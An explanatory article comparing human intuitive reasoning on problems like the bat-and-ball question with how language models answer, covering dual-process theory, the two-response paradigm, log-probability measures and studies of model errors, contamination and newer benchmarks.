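# Comparing human intuition and language model cognition: the measurements and what they show

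## Fast thinking in people and the way a language model answers

Psychologists use the bat-and-ball problem, a short arithmetic question, to study how people think when they answer quickly. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people quickly and confidently answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

Researchers now put this question and others like it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some models have made the same mistake. The resemblance might be limited to the answer, or a model might also get to 10 cents in something like the way a person does. Finding out requires measuring both, but the same methods don't work on both. A psychologist can time a person but can't read off the probability of each answer the person might have given. Researchers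 can usually read off those probabilities for a model, but they can't time it in a comparable way.

If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so together they cost 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, and x is 0.05. People who answer 10 cents seem to have solved x + 1.00 = 1.10 instead, as if the bat cost a dollar. *Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) uses equations of the same form to build new versions of the problem. In one, a park holds 140 adults and children, with 100 more adults than children. The tempting answer is 40 children, but the correct answer is 20.

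Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick published 59 studies of the bat-and-ball problem in 2023, with more than 70,000 participants. One of their experiments suggested that most people reach 10 cents by plain subtraction, as Nick Byrd recounts in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. A quick check would show the mistake, since a 10-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. Even when Meyer and Frederick told online participants that 10 cents was wrong, nearly half stuck to it. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a version with a drill and a hammer, 67 percent of 4,407 people gave the tempting answer and 26 percent gave the right one.

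Many items in this research come in two versions. The competitor version sets a tempting wrong answer against the correct one (psychologists usually call it a conflict problem), and the control version removes the competition. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* (Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues, 2018) describes a control version of the bat-and-ball problem in which the bat costs $1, rather than $1 more than the ball, so 10 cents is the correct answer. Another common item uses a base rate, which is the share of each group in a population. For example, a study has 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a randomly chosen participant is strong. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the base rate favors an engineer. The control version swaps the two numbers, so that both point to a boxer.

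### Fast thinking and deliberation

Fast thinking (System 1) yields an answer quickly, with little effort and little use of working memory, the limited store in which people hold whatever they are working on. An adult asked for half of $100 thinks this way. Deliberation (System 2) is slower, takes more effort and draws on working memory. The intuitive answer to an item is the first that comes to mind, whether right or wrong. Bago and De Neys (2017) stress this in *Fast logic?*, noting that a lucky guess is correct without any deliberation and that people sometimes go wrong because they think too much.

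The best-known dual-process theory, popularized by Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, treats deliberation as a way of correcting first thoughts. On a competitor item, the wrong answer comes to mind first, and the person may then deliberate, notice the mistake and replace the answer. Deliberating takes effort, which people tend to avoid, so most people stop at 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. According to the theory, those who answer 5 cents first thought of 10 cents and then corrected themselves.

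Several findings suggested that people think of a wrong answer first and then correct it. In one early study, correct answers to problems with a tempting wrong answer came much more slowly than wrong ones. Evans and Curtis-Holmes gave one group two seconds per problem, and that group made more errors than one with unlimited time. Frederick noticed that people who solved the bat-and-ball problem had often first considered the wrong answer of 10 cents, judging by their own reports and their scribbles in the margin. Bago and De Neys point out that the timing data show only that correct answers take time, not that a wrong answer came before them. Someone might start deliberating at once and never think of 10 cents.

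### The two-response paradigm

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook introduced a more direct test in 2011, the two-response paradigm, in which people answer every problem twice. A typical recent version runs like this:

1. The participant briefly sees a pattern, for instance four dots in a three-by-three grid, and has to remember it.
2. The problem appears. The participant gives the first answer that comes to mind, before a deadline and with the pattern still in memory.
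3. The participant picks the pattern out of a few candidates. Many experimenters also ask how confident the participant is in the answer.
4. The same problem appears again, without deadline or pattern, and the participant takes as long as they like over a final answer.

The deadline leaves little time to deliberate, and remembering the pattern takes up working memory needed for deliberation. Thompson's early experiments relied only on an instruction to answer quickly, so participants could think the problem through and then report the result as their first thought.

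Earlier studies used long problem texts, for which pilot tests had pointed to a time limit of 12 seconds. That leaves plenty of time to think. Bago and De Neys used much shorter texts and asked 52 people just to read the problems and click on any answer, which took an average of 2.92 seconds for base-rate items and 2.62 seconds for syllogisms (two premises and a conclusion, where people judge whether the conclusion follows). They set the deadline at 3 seconds, reasoning that someone who answers in the time it takes to read the question can't have done much else. They then ran the experiment with the instruction alone, with the deadline, with a memory load, and with both deadline and load, and the results hardly varied.

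People who finish with the right answer often start with it, whereas they should start with the wrong one if deliberation works by correction. Bago and De Neys frequently found correct first answers to competitor items, and people gave these answers quickly and with high confidence. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) ran seven studies on the bat-and-ball problem, the standard illustration of the corrective view, and again found that correct final answers had often been correct from the start.

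Without training, most participants get the problem wrong both times. The finding concerns the minority who finish with the correct answer, and it undercuts the assumption that they got there by correcting a wrong first answer. Such corrections do happen, but De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls them the exception. He also cites a large study in which Lawson, Larrick and Soll limited people's deliberation on a wide range of similar tasks, and accuracy dropped from 62 to 52 percent. That ten-point loss is real, but far smaller than one would expect if correct answers depended on deliberation.

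People who answer wrongly often show some sign that they sense a problem. Brisson and colleagues timed people on syllogisms. When participants wrongly rejected a simple valid argument because its conclusion was unbelievable, they took 8.2 seconds on average, against 6.0 seconds for control items they got right. The delay disappeared with the matching invalid arguments, where wrong answers came faster if anything, so people don't sense a problem in every case. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, had 45 people judge base-rate items, sometimes with the instruction to ignore the numbers and go by the stereotype alone. A clash between numbers and stereotype slowed judgments from about 6.1 to 7.6 seconds, and the slowdown did not depend reliably on which instruction people had. Those times include typing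 in a probability, but six seconds is still long for supposedly fast thinking.

### The revised theory

The corrective view also has a problem that no timing data could solve. A person has to know when to start deliberating. If the cue is a clash between the intuitive answer and the answer that deliberation would give, the person can notice it only after deliberating.

De Neys gets around this by moving both answers into fast thinking. A competitor item can bring the tempting answer and the correct one to mind together, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Uncertainty depends on how close the strengths are:

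U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Here I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitive answers. When U rises above a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 give U = 0.5, and the person gives the stronger answer. Strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give U = 0.9, and the person deliberates. If only one answer comes to mind, U is 1 minus its strength, and if none does, U is 1. Deliberation then changes the strengths, for example by suppressing one answer or by finding an argument for the other. It ends once U falls below the threshold. Deliberation may just as well produce a justification for the wrong answer.

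On this account, people who answer 10 cents may have had a weaker pull towards 5 cents all along. The strength of each pull comes mostly from practice. Valerjev and Dujmović (2023), in *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, give the example of a professional statistician, for whom the numbers in a base-rate item may outweigh the stereotype that sways most people.

This is easy to believe about base-rate problems, where the difference between 995 and 5 is obvious, but harder to believe about the bat-and-ball problem, where the correct answer seems to need algebra. Training experiments support it. Franiatte and colleagues gave French speakers three practice problems of each type, each followed by a short explanation in plain language. Most of the trained participants then gave correct first responses under time pressure and memory load. Practice without explanation helps much less. In *Do we debias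 ourselves?*, participants worked through 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem in an hour, and their first and final answers mostly stayed wrong.

The revision faces serious objections, and De Neys himself grants one of them. Nobody knows how short a deadline or how heavy a memory load is needed to rule out deliberation, so a defender of the older view can always say the constraints were too mild. Experimenters respond by tightening them. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025), which asked people to rate short vignettes, cut the deadline from 6 to 5.5 seconds and changed the pattern from four crosses in a three-by-three grid to five in a four-by-four grid. De Neys reports that such changes typically don't alter the results, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that deliberation was ruled out.

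Meyer and Frederick accept that some people solve the bat-and-ball problem without reflection, but they doubt that most correct answers are reached that way. Byrd's research, in which people thought aloud while they worked, doesn't settle much because the rate of correct but unreflective answers ranged so widely, from about 20 to 80 percent, with the higher figures on the bat-and-ball problem.

Feiman (2023) objects to the method as a whole in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*. Competitor items measure how one process interferes with another, which reveals little about how either process works on its own. The objection also applies to models, since researchers test them on the same items.

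### What the cognitive reflection test measures

Frederick made the bat-and-ball problem part of a three-item cognitive reflection test in 2005. The other two items also have a tempting wrong answer. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The correct answer is five minutes, and the tempting one is 100. The other asks when a patch of lily pads covers half a lake if it doubles every day and fills the lake on day 48. The correct answer is day 47, and the tempting one is day 24. The bat-and-ball problem is the hardest of the three. In a meta-analysis of 118 studies, cited in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, 32 percent of answers to it were correct, compared with 40 percent for the widgets and 48 percent for the lily pads.

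Frederick tentatively suggested that the test measures a disposition to stop and reflect as well as the ability to do arithmetic, but it may measure only mathematical ability. In *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, Sinayev and Peters (2015) separated reflection from numeric ability in two studies. They found that numeric ability explained why high scorers make better decisions, and that reflection added nothing to the explanation. *Slower is not always better* (2017) likewise argues, from response times, that reluctance to think plays only a limited part in people's scores.

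Supporters and critics of the test then ran an experiment together. Meyer and colleagues include Frederick and Kahneman, as well as Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, who had argued that the test measures only mathematical ability. The team compared an eight-item reflection test with eight ordinary maths items from a US graduate entrance exam. The two scores correlated at 0.75, which partly supports the critics. The reflection test explained 20 percent less of the variation in numeracy than the maths items did, but it explained 16 percent more of the variation in beliefs (about evolution, religion and the paranormal, among other things), 30 percent more in choices about risk and delay, and 38 percent more in performance on trick questions without maths.

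The study's best evidence that reflection is separate from mathematical ability comes from letting participants retry the items they had missed. Once they were told which items these were and could try again, the average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. People who know an answer is wrong no longer have to notice the error themselves, so they only have to do the maths. If reflection is a separate ability, second-chance scores should therefore look more like maths scores, and they did. They predicted numeracy much better than the original scores did, but added almost nothing to the original scores in predicting choices about risk and delay.

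Meyer and colleagues concede that their strongest claims depend on a statistical correction for unreliable scores. Their data also offer some support for the critics. People missed 5.3 items on average and corrected only 1.2 of them after learning they were wrong, so failing to stop and think can't account for most of the errors. The test seems to measure both reflection and arithmetic, which makes it awkward to use on a language model, since a model that answers 5 cents may simply be good at arithmetic.

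### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word; "ball" is usually one token, and a rare surname may take several. The model turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, a few dozen in many models and around a hundred in some large ones. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens, an operation that engineers call attention, and then transforms each list on its own. After the last layer the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

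p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. It produces a probability for each possible next token. Separate software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The first pass processes the whole question at once, and each new token after that needs its own pass.

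The log-probability margin is the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the competing wrong one. Suppose a model is given the bat-and-ball problem and the opening of an answer, up to "$0.", and that "05" and "10" are single tokens. If, to use invented numbers, the model gives the correct "05" a probability of 0.3 and the tempting "10" a probability of 0.6, the margin is ln 0.3 − ln 0.6, or about −0.69. The minus sign means that the model gives a higher probability to the tempting answer, and the size shows how much higher. A person's written answer provides no equivalent measure, and a confidence rating is a poor substitute.

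A model can also write text before it answers, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. If the trace contains the line "2x = 0.10", that line is part of the input to every later pass, and all that remains is to halve ten cents. The trace works as scratch paper, and it also lengthens the sequence of computation. A model with 80 layers that writes 500 tokens before its answer goes through about 40,000 layer steps in sequence, compared with 80 for an answer that starts immediately.

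How much a model writes depends largely on its training. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. Given a maths question, it may continue with the answer, or with nine more questions, because exam papers look like that. An instruct model is the same network after further training to follow instructions. Instruct models often show their working unprompted, so an experimenter who wants an immediate answer has to ask for only the number. A reasoning model has had additional training, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, to write a reasoning trace before answering, sometimes thousands of tokens long. The forward pass works the same way in all of them. A report that "the model" answered 5 cents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of model it was and whether it wrote a trace.

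The definitions of fast thinking and deliberation describe human processing in terms of effort and working memory, and whether anything in a model corresponds to either is an open question. The definitions therefore don't justify equating a model's immediate answer with fast thinking, or its reasoning trace with deliberation. Also, if people can answer 5 cents quickly, under cognitive load and without correcting themselves, then an immediate answer of 5 cents from a model is not evidence of hidden deliberation.

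### Why a model has no response time

Response time is the time from the presentation of an item to a person's answer. It includes reading the item and moving the mouse, which is why Bago and De Neys measured reading separately. Response time is useful because the same person takes longer on some items than others, and researchers can infer something from these differences about how the person processes each item before answering.

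A forward pass has no such differences. A standard model with 80 layers uses all 80 on both the easy question about half of $100 and the harder one about the bat and the ball. Longer texts do require more arithmetic per pass, because attention has more tokens to cover. Some models send each token through only part of each layer, but that part is normally a fixed size. A few experimental designs let tokens skip the remaining layers or go through layers more than once, and the argument would need rethinking for those.

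The time a user waits for a model's answer depends on the chips, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling, so it can't stand in for a person's response time. On a slower machine, the wait is longer but the model's probabilities stay the same, apart from rounding. For the same reason, an experimenter can't meaningfully put a model under a 3-second deadline. The nearest equivalent is to forbid the reasoning trace.

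So researchers use substitutes. For each one, they look for a human-model match, meaning statistical agreement between a human measure and a model measure over the same items.

- Answers. The experimenter counts how often a model gives the correct answer, the tempting one or something else, and sets the counts beside human error rates. This works with any model, including those that companies offer only as a chat service, but it leaves the processing out entirely.
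- Probabilities. These include the log-probability margin and, for ordinary reading, surprisal: the negative log probability that a model gives a word in its context, which is high when the word is unexpected. Many companies don't release the probabilities of their best models.
- Layer measures. The logit lens, for example, reads a next-token prediction from an intermediate layer as if it were the last. An experimenter can then see whether the tempting answer leads halfway up the stack and loses by the end. Depth takes the place of time here, and that is an analogy. Layers come in a fixed order, but nothing about them corresponds to a person's seconds. The method also needs access to the model's internals.
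- Trace length. The number of tokens that a model writes before its answer varies from item to item, as response time does, which makes it the closest substitute in form. It also varies with training and with the wording of the instructions, and a model may write at length about a question that it could have answered correctly at once.

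## Which answers people and models give to questions that invite a wrong intuition

The most direct way to compare people and models is to ask both the same questions and count their answers. Early studies gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the three original items of the cognitive reflection test. Three answers are too few for statistics, and GPT-3's training text probably contained the items and their solutions, so it could have copied any correct answer.

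Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, used 200 new questions instead. Of these, 150 follow the three patterns of the reflection test, 50 for each: one price that exceeds another by a given amount, machines that make widgets, and something that keeps doubling. In one doubling question, a colony of bats that doubles every day takes 60 days to fill a cave, and the question is when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, and the tempting one is 30.

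The other 50 questions are semantic illusions, which contain a false detail that readers tend to miss. The classic example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Semantic illusions require no arithmetic, so they avoid the main problem with the reflection test, which is that it partly measures mathematical ability.

The researchers sorted every answer by hand as correct, intuitive (the wrong answer that the question was built to suggest) or atypical (any other mistake). For the semantic illusions, they also checked whether the model knew the relevant fact. For example, one question asks about the architect of the Sagrada Família but puts the church in the wrong place. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers reset it and asked where the church is. If it couldn't say Barcelona, they reclassified its answer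 as atypical, because it lacked the knowledge to notice the error. They describe no such check for people, so some of the human errors on these questions may reflect ignorance.

The researchers recruited 500 people online and dropped 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help. The remaining 455 each answered four questions, one of each kind.

### From GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4

Hagendorff and colleagues tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the versions of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they call ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. All of these are now obsolete, but the sequence is still instructive. On the 150 reflection problems, the answers divided as follows:

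| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive but wrong | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 with an instruction to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4 with an instruction not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The smallest models mostly produced nonsense, such as "a lot". GPT-3-curie answered 15 percent of the questions correctly, but it tended to repeat whichever number a question mentioned most often. That number happens to be the right answer to the widget questions, which accounted for nearly all of the model's correct answers.

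As the models grew, they gave fewer nonsensical answers and more intuitive but wrong ones. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave these wrong answers more often than people did, while ChatGPT gave them less often. The same pattern appeared with semantic illusions, where GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the intuitive wrong answer 72 percent of the time and people did so 64 percent of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 answered 74 percent of them correctly, and ChatGPT-4 answered 88 percent.

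Earlier models had replied with a phrase or a sentence, but 97 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's answers and about 85 percent of ChatGPT-4's included some written reasoning. To test whether this reasoning explained the improvement in accuracy, the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, and the written reasoning disappeared. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy didn't change significantly, and ChatGPT-4 still answered 88 percent of the questions correctly, down from 95 percent.

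Size probably doesn't explain the change either, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by further training GPT-3-davinci-003. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that this training relied more on human feedback, or that it included many problems of the same kind. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to settle the matter.

### Whether a tempting wrong answer reveals a fast process

When a person answers 30 days, the answer may come from fast thinking or from deliberation that went wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that a language model's intuitive errors "can only stem from a system-1-like process", because the model has no mechanism for deliberating internally.

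If a model can't deliberate internally, then every answer it gives without a reasoning trace comes from a "system-1-like" process, including the correct ones. Hagendorff and colleagues accept this, and describe ChatGPT-4's unexplained correct answers as well-developed intuition. But this means the label follows from the premise, and the errors are no evidence about the process, since GPT-3-davinci-003 would have received the same label if it had correctly answered 59 days.

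The premise is also an assumption about what happens inside a forward pass, but the study measured only answers. Some layers could compute a tempting answer that later layers revise, and a count of answers can't rule this out. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend looking at the models' internal activity, and other researchers have since examined models' intermediate layers on problems of this kind.

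Their own data also show that tempting answers can follow written reasoning, which makes a model's wrong answer about as ambiguous as a person's. In one experiment, they added the words "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each question. GPT-3-davinci-003 then wrote out its reasoning every time but still gave the tempting answer to 29 percent of the questions. In the main experiment, ChatGPT-3.5 gave the tempting answer 15 percent of the time, and only 3 percent of its answers lacked written reasoning, so at least 12 percent of its answers included both written reasoning and the tempting error.

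Hagendorff and colleagues say they don't equate the two kinds of processing, and "system-1-like" is a hedge. These objections don't change the finding that the same wording led people and some models towards the same wrong number. That finding needs an explanation, whatever the process is called.

Even that match is looser than it looks from the percentages. The human figure of 55 percent combines people who see through such questions with people who don't. The model figure of 80 percent comes from one system that answered each of 150 questions once, with randomness in its word choice turned off. People and a model can also have similar error rates while missing entirely different questions, as when people miss the first half of a test and the model misses the second. A stronger test would be whether the same questions are hard for both, but Hagendorff and colleagues had only about nine human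 answers per question, because their 455 participants answered four each.

*Do Large Language Models reason like us?* summarizes a similar experiment by Yax, Anlló and Palminteri, who gave people and a dozen models new versions of the reflection test and the Linda problem. In the Linda problem, people read a description of a politically active woman and often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The models fell into the same three generations. The first gave nonsense answers, the second made human-like errors, and the third was more accurate than people. But only a few models gave correct answers and tempting wrong ones in proportions close to people's, and the questions that were hardest for people weren't always hardest for the models.

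When retested a few months later, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave different results, not always better ones. OpenAI often changes its models without announcing it, so a match between their answers and people's may no longer hold when someone tries to replicate it.

### Beliefs that interfere with logic

Some competitor items invite a wrong answer through something people already believe, rather than through an easy calculation as reflection problems do. For example, people often accept the argument that all students read, some people who read write essays, and therefore some students write essays. The conclusion is true, but the argument isn't valid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. The flaw is easier to see if "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", which gives the conclusion that some students are professors. People reason better when a problem's content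 supports the logical answer than when it conflicts with it, which psychologists call a content effect. In an early experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new problems of three kinds, including syllogisms, and gave them to people and to five main models from Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. On the syllogisms, every model, like people, did better when a conclusion's believability matched its logical validity. People's main mistake was to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises, and they paid more attention to the logic when a conclusion was unbelievable. Three of the five models showed the same pattern.

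In an easier task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Both nearly always chose the logical ending, even though it contradicted real-world facts.

The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards one must turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The correct answer is the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people instead choose the D and the 3, but the 3 doesn't help because the rule allows any letter behind it. People do much better when the rule is that drinkers of alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show a beer, a soda and two ages.

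Lampinen and colleagues required everyone to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People as a group did no better than chance. The slowest 15 percent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models generally did better than people, and they also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones.

People and models made different errors. People tended to pick the two cards the rule mentions, or else both letters or both numbers. The models made these mistakes less often and more often picked the card to which the rule does not apply, such as the F. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. Lampinen and colleagues adjusted the models' probabilities to account for how likely each answer was regardless of the question, and without that adjustment the models' errors sometimes looked more human.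 People could also click on one card, reconsider and change their choice, while a model had to output both cards at once.

Unlike Hagendorff and colleagues, this team had enough data to compare individual items. Syllogisms that were hard for people tended to be hard for models, even among problems with the same combination of belief and logic, and the same was true of the sentence completions. This conflicts with the impression given by Yax, Anlló and Palminteri, but the tasks were different and the relationship is weak. The reported statistics convert to correlations of roughly 0.26 for the syllogisms and 0.12 for the completions.

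Lampinen and colleagues also compared models' confidence with human response times. They measured confidence as the gap in log probability between a model's first and second choices. On syllogisms and sentence completions, models were less confident on problems that took people longer, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem and whether the model was right. This link was also weak, with correlations of roughly 0.1. They found no link on the Wason task, the only one of the three tasks on which slower people clearly gave better answers.

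Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for content effects in language models. A model may imitate the bad arguments people wrote in its training text. Or it may develop the same habit independently, because most text describes believable things, so expecting believable conclusions helps it predict text. People may have acquired the habit for a similar reason, since they mostly reason about familiar situations.

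*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys a wider range of human-like biases and traces them to the training text, the architecture and training on human ratings. Training on human ratings seems to matter least for content effects. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the instruct model Flan-PaLM 2 behaved much like the base model PaLM 2-L.

### What new wording rules out

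All these researchers wrote new items to guard against contamination, where a test question, or something close to it, appears in a model's training text. Companies rarely disclose that text, so outsiders usually can't check. A new question rules out the simplest form of contamination, because a model can't have memorized that the cave was half full on day 59 if nobody had asked about that cave before.

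But a model doesn't need to have seen a question before to answer it correctly if it has seen many of the same type. Hagendorff and colleagues retested GPT-3-davinci-003 with solved examples before each question. Two examples raised its accuracy on the widget problems from 2 to 92 percent. Seven examples raised it from 12 to 92 percent on the doubling problems, and 30 raised it from 0 to 78 percent on the bat-and-ball problems.

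Each type of problem has a simple recipe: repeat the stated time, subtract one from the total, or subtract one price from the other and halve the result. A model that has learned to subtract one from the total will get every new cave or lily pad problem right, but it would fail if asked when the cave was a quarter full, because the answer is then two days before the end. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have included enough such problems for some models to solve them from memory. They consider this less likely for semantic illusions, which are far more varied. Even on semantic illusions, ten or more solved examples raised GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy from 18 percent to at least 64 percent, though the examples may simply have indicated that the questions could contain a trick.

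Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that there is no agreed threshold for how different a question must be to count as new. Changing only the names in a story is clearly not enough. They add that people also depend on earlier exposure. Someone may have learned the trick behind the bat-and-ball problem at school, for example, and psychologists disagree about how much such experience inflates human scores.

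A better check is to change a familiar question so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and his son needs an operation, but the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models reliably gave this answer, but they also gave it to altered versions in which the mother died instead of the father, or in which the surgeon was explicitly a man.

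The control version of the bat-and-ball problem, where 10 cents is correct, would work the same way. A model that answers 5 cents is probably reproducing the solution to the famous problem. People who wrongly answer 10 cents to the original get this version right. Contamination can therefore lead a model to make fewer errors than people on the standard problem and unusual errors on the altered one.

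Grzankowski and colleagues see a resemblance between models' errors on the altered surgeon riddle and the Moses illusion in people. In both cases, a question that looks familiar brings up a learned answer before the details are checked. This is a plausible description of the error, but it doesn't establish that people and models make it through the same mechanism. Grzankowski and colleagues also acknowledge that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle.

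### Newer models and easy questions

ChatGPT-4 had stopped giving the tempting answer to the reflection problems, so later tests have looked for other questions that invite a wrong answer. Tang (2026) collected 100 questions in 20 categories for *BrainBench* and gave them to eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In a typical question, a customer has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and must decide whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but that would leave the car behind. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with a reasoning trace, answered 80.3 percent of the questions correctly, and the older GPT-4o answered 39.7 percent correctly.

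Models did best on questions about exponential growth, the lily-pad type, answering 95 percent correctly on average. Questions like the one about the rental car were among the hardest, at 40 percent. Tang suggests that models have seen many lily-pad problems in training. For people, the order is presumably reversed. In the meta-analysis of the reflection test, people answered the original lily-pad question correctly less than half the time, while hardly anyone would forget to bring the car.

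"Presumably" is necessary because Tang didn't test any people. The questions are supposed to be trivial for an average adult, but psychologists have been surprised before by what average adults get wrong. Tang also describes ten runs per question but reports 300 answers per model for 100 questions, which is three runs per question. And because Tang took the categories from known model failures, the scores can't show how often models fail on simple questions in general.

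Answering that someone should walk to return a rental car looks like an intuitive error, because a prominent cue suggests an answer that is usually right. If people don't make this error, an error can look intuitive even though human intuition doesn't produce it. On three of the questions, all eight models were wrong in every run.

More recent models do much better on a test of the same sort. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people should find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The prompts come in 136 families, each made up of one question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). When a model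 had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all four prompts in a family, the average for the top five fell to 85.8 percent. The top scorer, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent.

This gap matters for all the comparisons so far, because a single answer per question doesn't show how easily a slight rewording or another try can change it. The families also offer some protection against contamination, because a memorized answer to one member won't necessarily fit the other three.

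Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the strongest models now fail mostly at seeing rather than at resisting a tempting wrong answer. Here too, the questions were selected for model weaknesses, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the high scores more impressive. It also means that the test can't show whether the models share people's characteristic errors, because a question that fooled people but none of the models would have been excluded.

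*CogGym* (2026) compares models with human data from experiments in 100 published papers, on topics such as moral judgment, causal reasoning and language, and finds no sign that stronger models match people less well. On the reflection problems, by contrast, models became less like people as they improved, with intuitive errors falling from 80 percent to none. Many of the *CogGym* experiments ask for judgments that have no correct answer, so a model can't diverge from people simply by becoming more accurate. The match varied greatly, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it ranged from nearly perfect to almost none within a single topic and differed widely even between experiments in the same paper.

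### Intuitive judgments without a correct answer

Most people would say that an evening feels longer to someone watching a ceiling fan than to someone busy polishing silverware, though the opposite answer would not be a mistake. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) used comparisons like this to study five temporal illusions, which are known distortions in how long something seems to last. For example, an unexpected event seems longer than a repeated one, and an unfamiliar task seems longer than a routine one. Psychologists usually demonstrate these effects with pictures and sounds, but Bao and Srikumar turned them into 6,684 pairs of short stories and asked which event felt longer to the character or which took longer to read and process.

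Sixty people each answered 25 questions from a hand-edited set of 250. They were told to answer quickly and go with their first intuition. They showed the expected effect in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and perspective. Wherever people showed an effect, the 14 models leaned the same way, but more strongly. On average, the models chose the answer that psychology predicts 17 percentage points more often than people did. For the character with the empty evening, people chose it 70 percent of the time and models 84 percent.

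A busy evening feels shorter to the person living through it, but earlier experiments suggest that a few busy seconds feel longer, so the story about the silverware should seem longer to a reader. Both people and models shifted toward that answer when they were asked about the reader instead of the character, and the models shifted almost three times as far.

Models could show stronger effects than people without having stronger intuitions. One possible explanation, which Bao and Srikumar mention, is that models always output the most common human answer. If 70 percent of people would choose the empty evening, such a model would choose it 100 percent of the time and seem much more prone to the illusion than people are. Its answer would be closer to a prediction of the majority than to one person's judgment. Bao and Srikumar also suggest that random noise in the human answers could pull the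 human percentages towards 50.

Training data could contaminate these results even though the stories are new, because the theory behind them is in the psychology literature and a model could apply it to any story. Bao and Srikumar found that 38.6 percent of Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces referred to psychological research or a named theory, although the question hadn't asked for any. Those traces led to the predicted answer no more often than the others did (80.7 against 81.7 percent), so textbook knowledge probably doesn't explain the stronger effects. The model may still have used such knowledge, because a trace can omit things that influenced the answer.

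The comparison is also uneven as a test of fast thinking, because people had to answer on first intuition while some of the models wrote a reasoning trace before answering. People also read about a dull evening rather than experiencing one, so their answers may reflect a belief about time rather than a distorted perception. That arguably makes the comparison with models fairer, since models can learn such a belief from text.

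*Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (Zhao, 2026) examines judgments about letters that are harder to explain by anything people have read. Zhao had three models rate thousands of invented words on nine scales, including size, brightness, speed and roughness. The words came in pairs that differ in one letter, such as "brev" and "brov", so the difference in ratings shows what the letter contributes. For example, the letter i made words seem small, bright and fast, and o made them seem large, dark and heavy.

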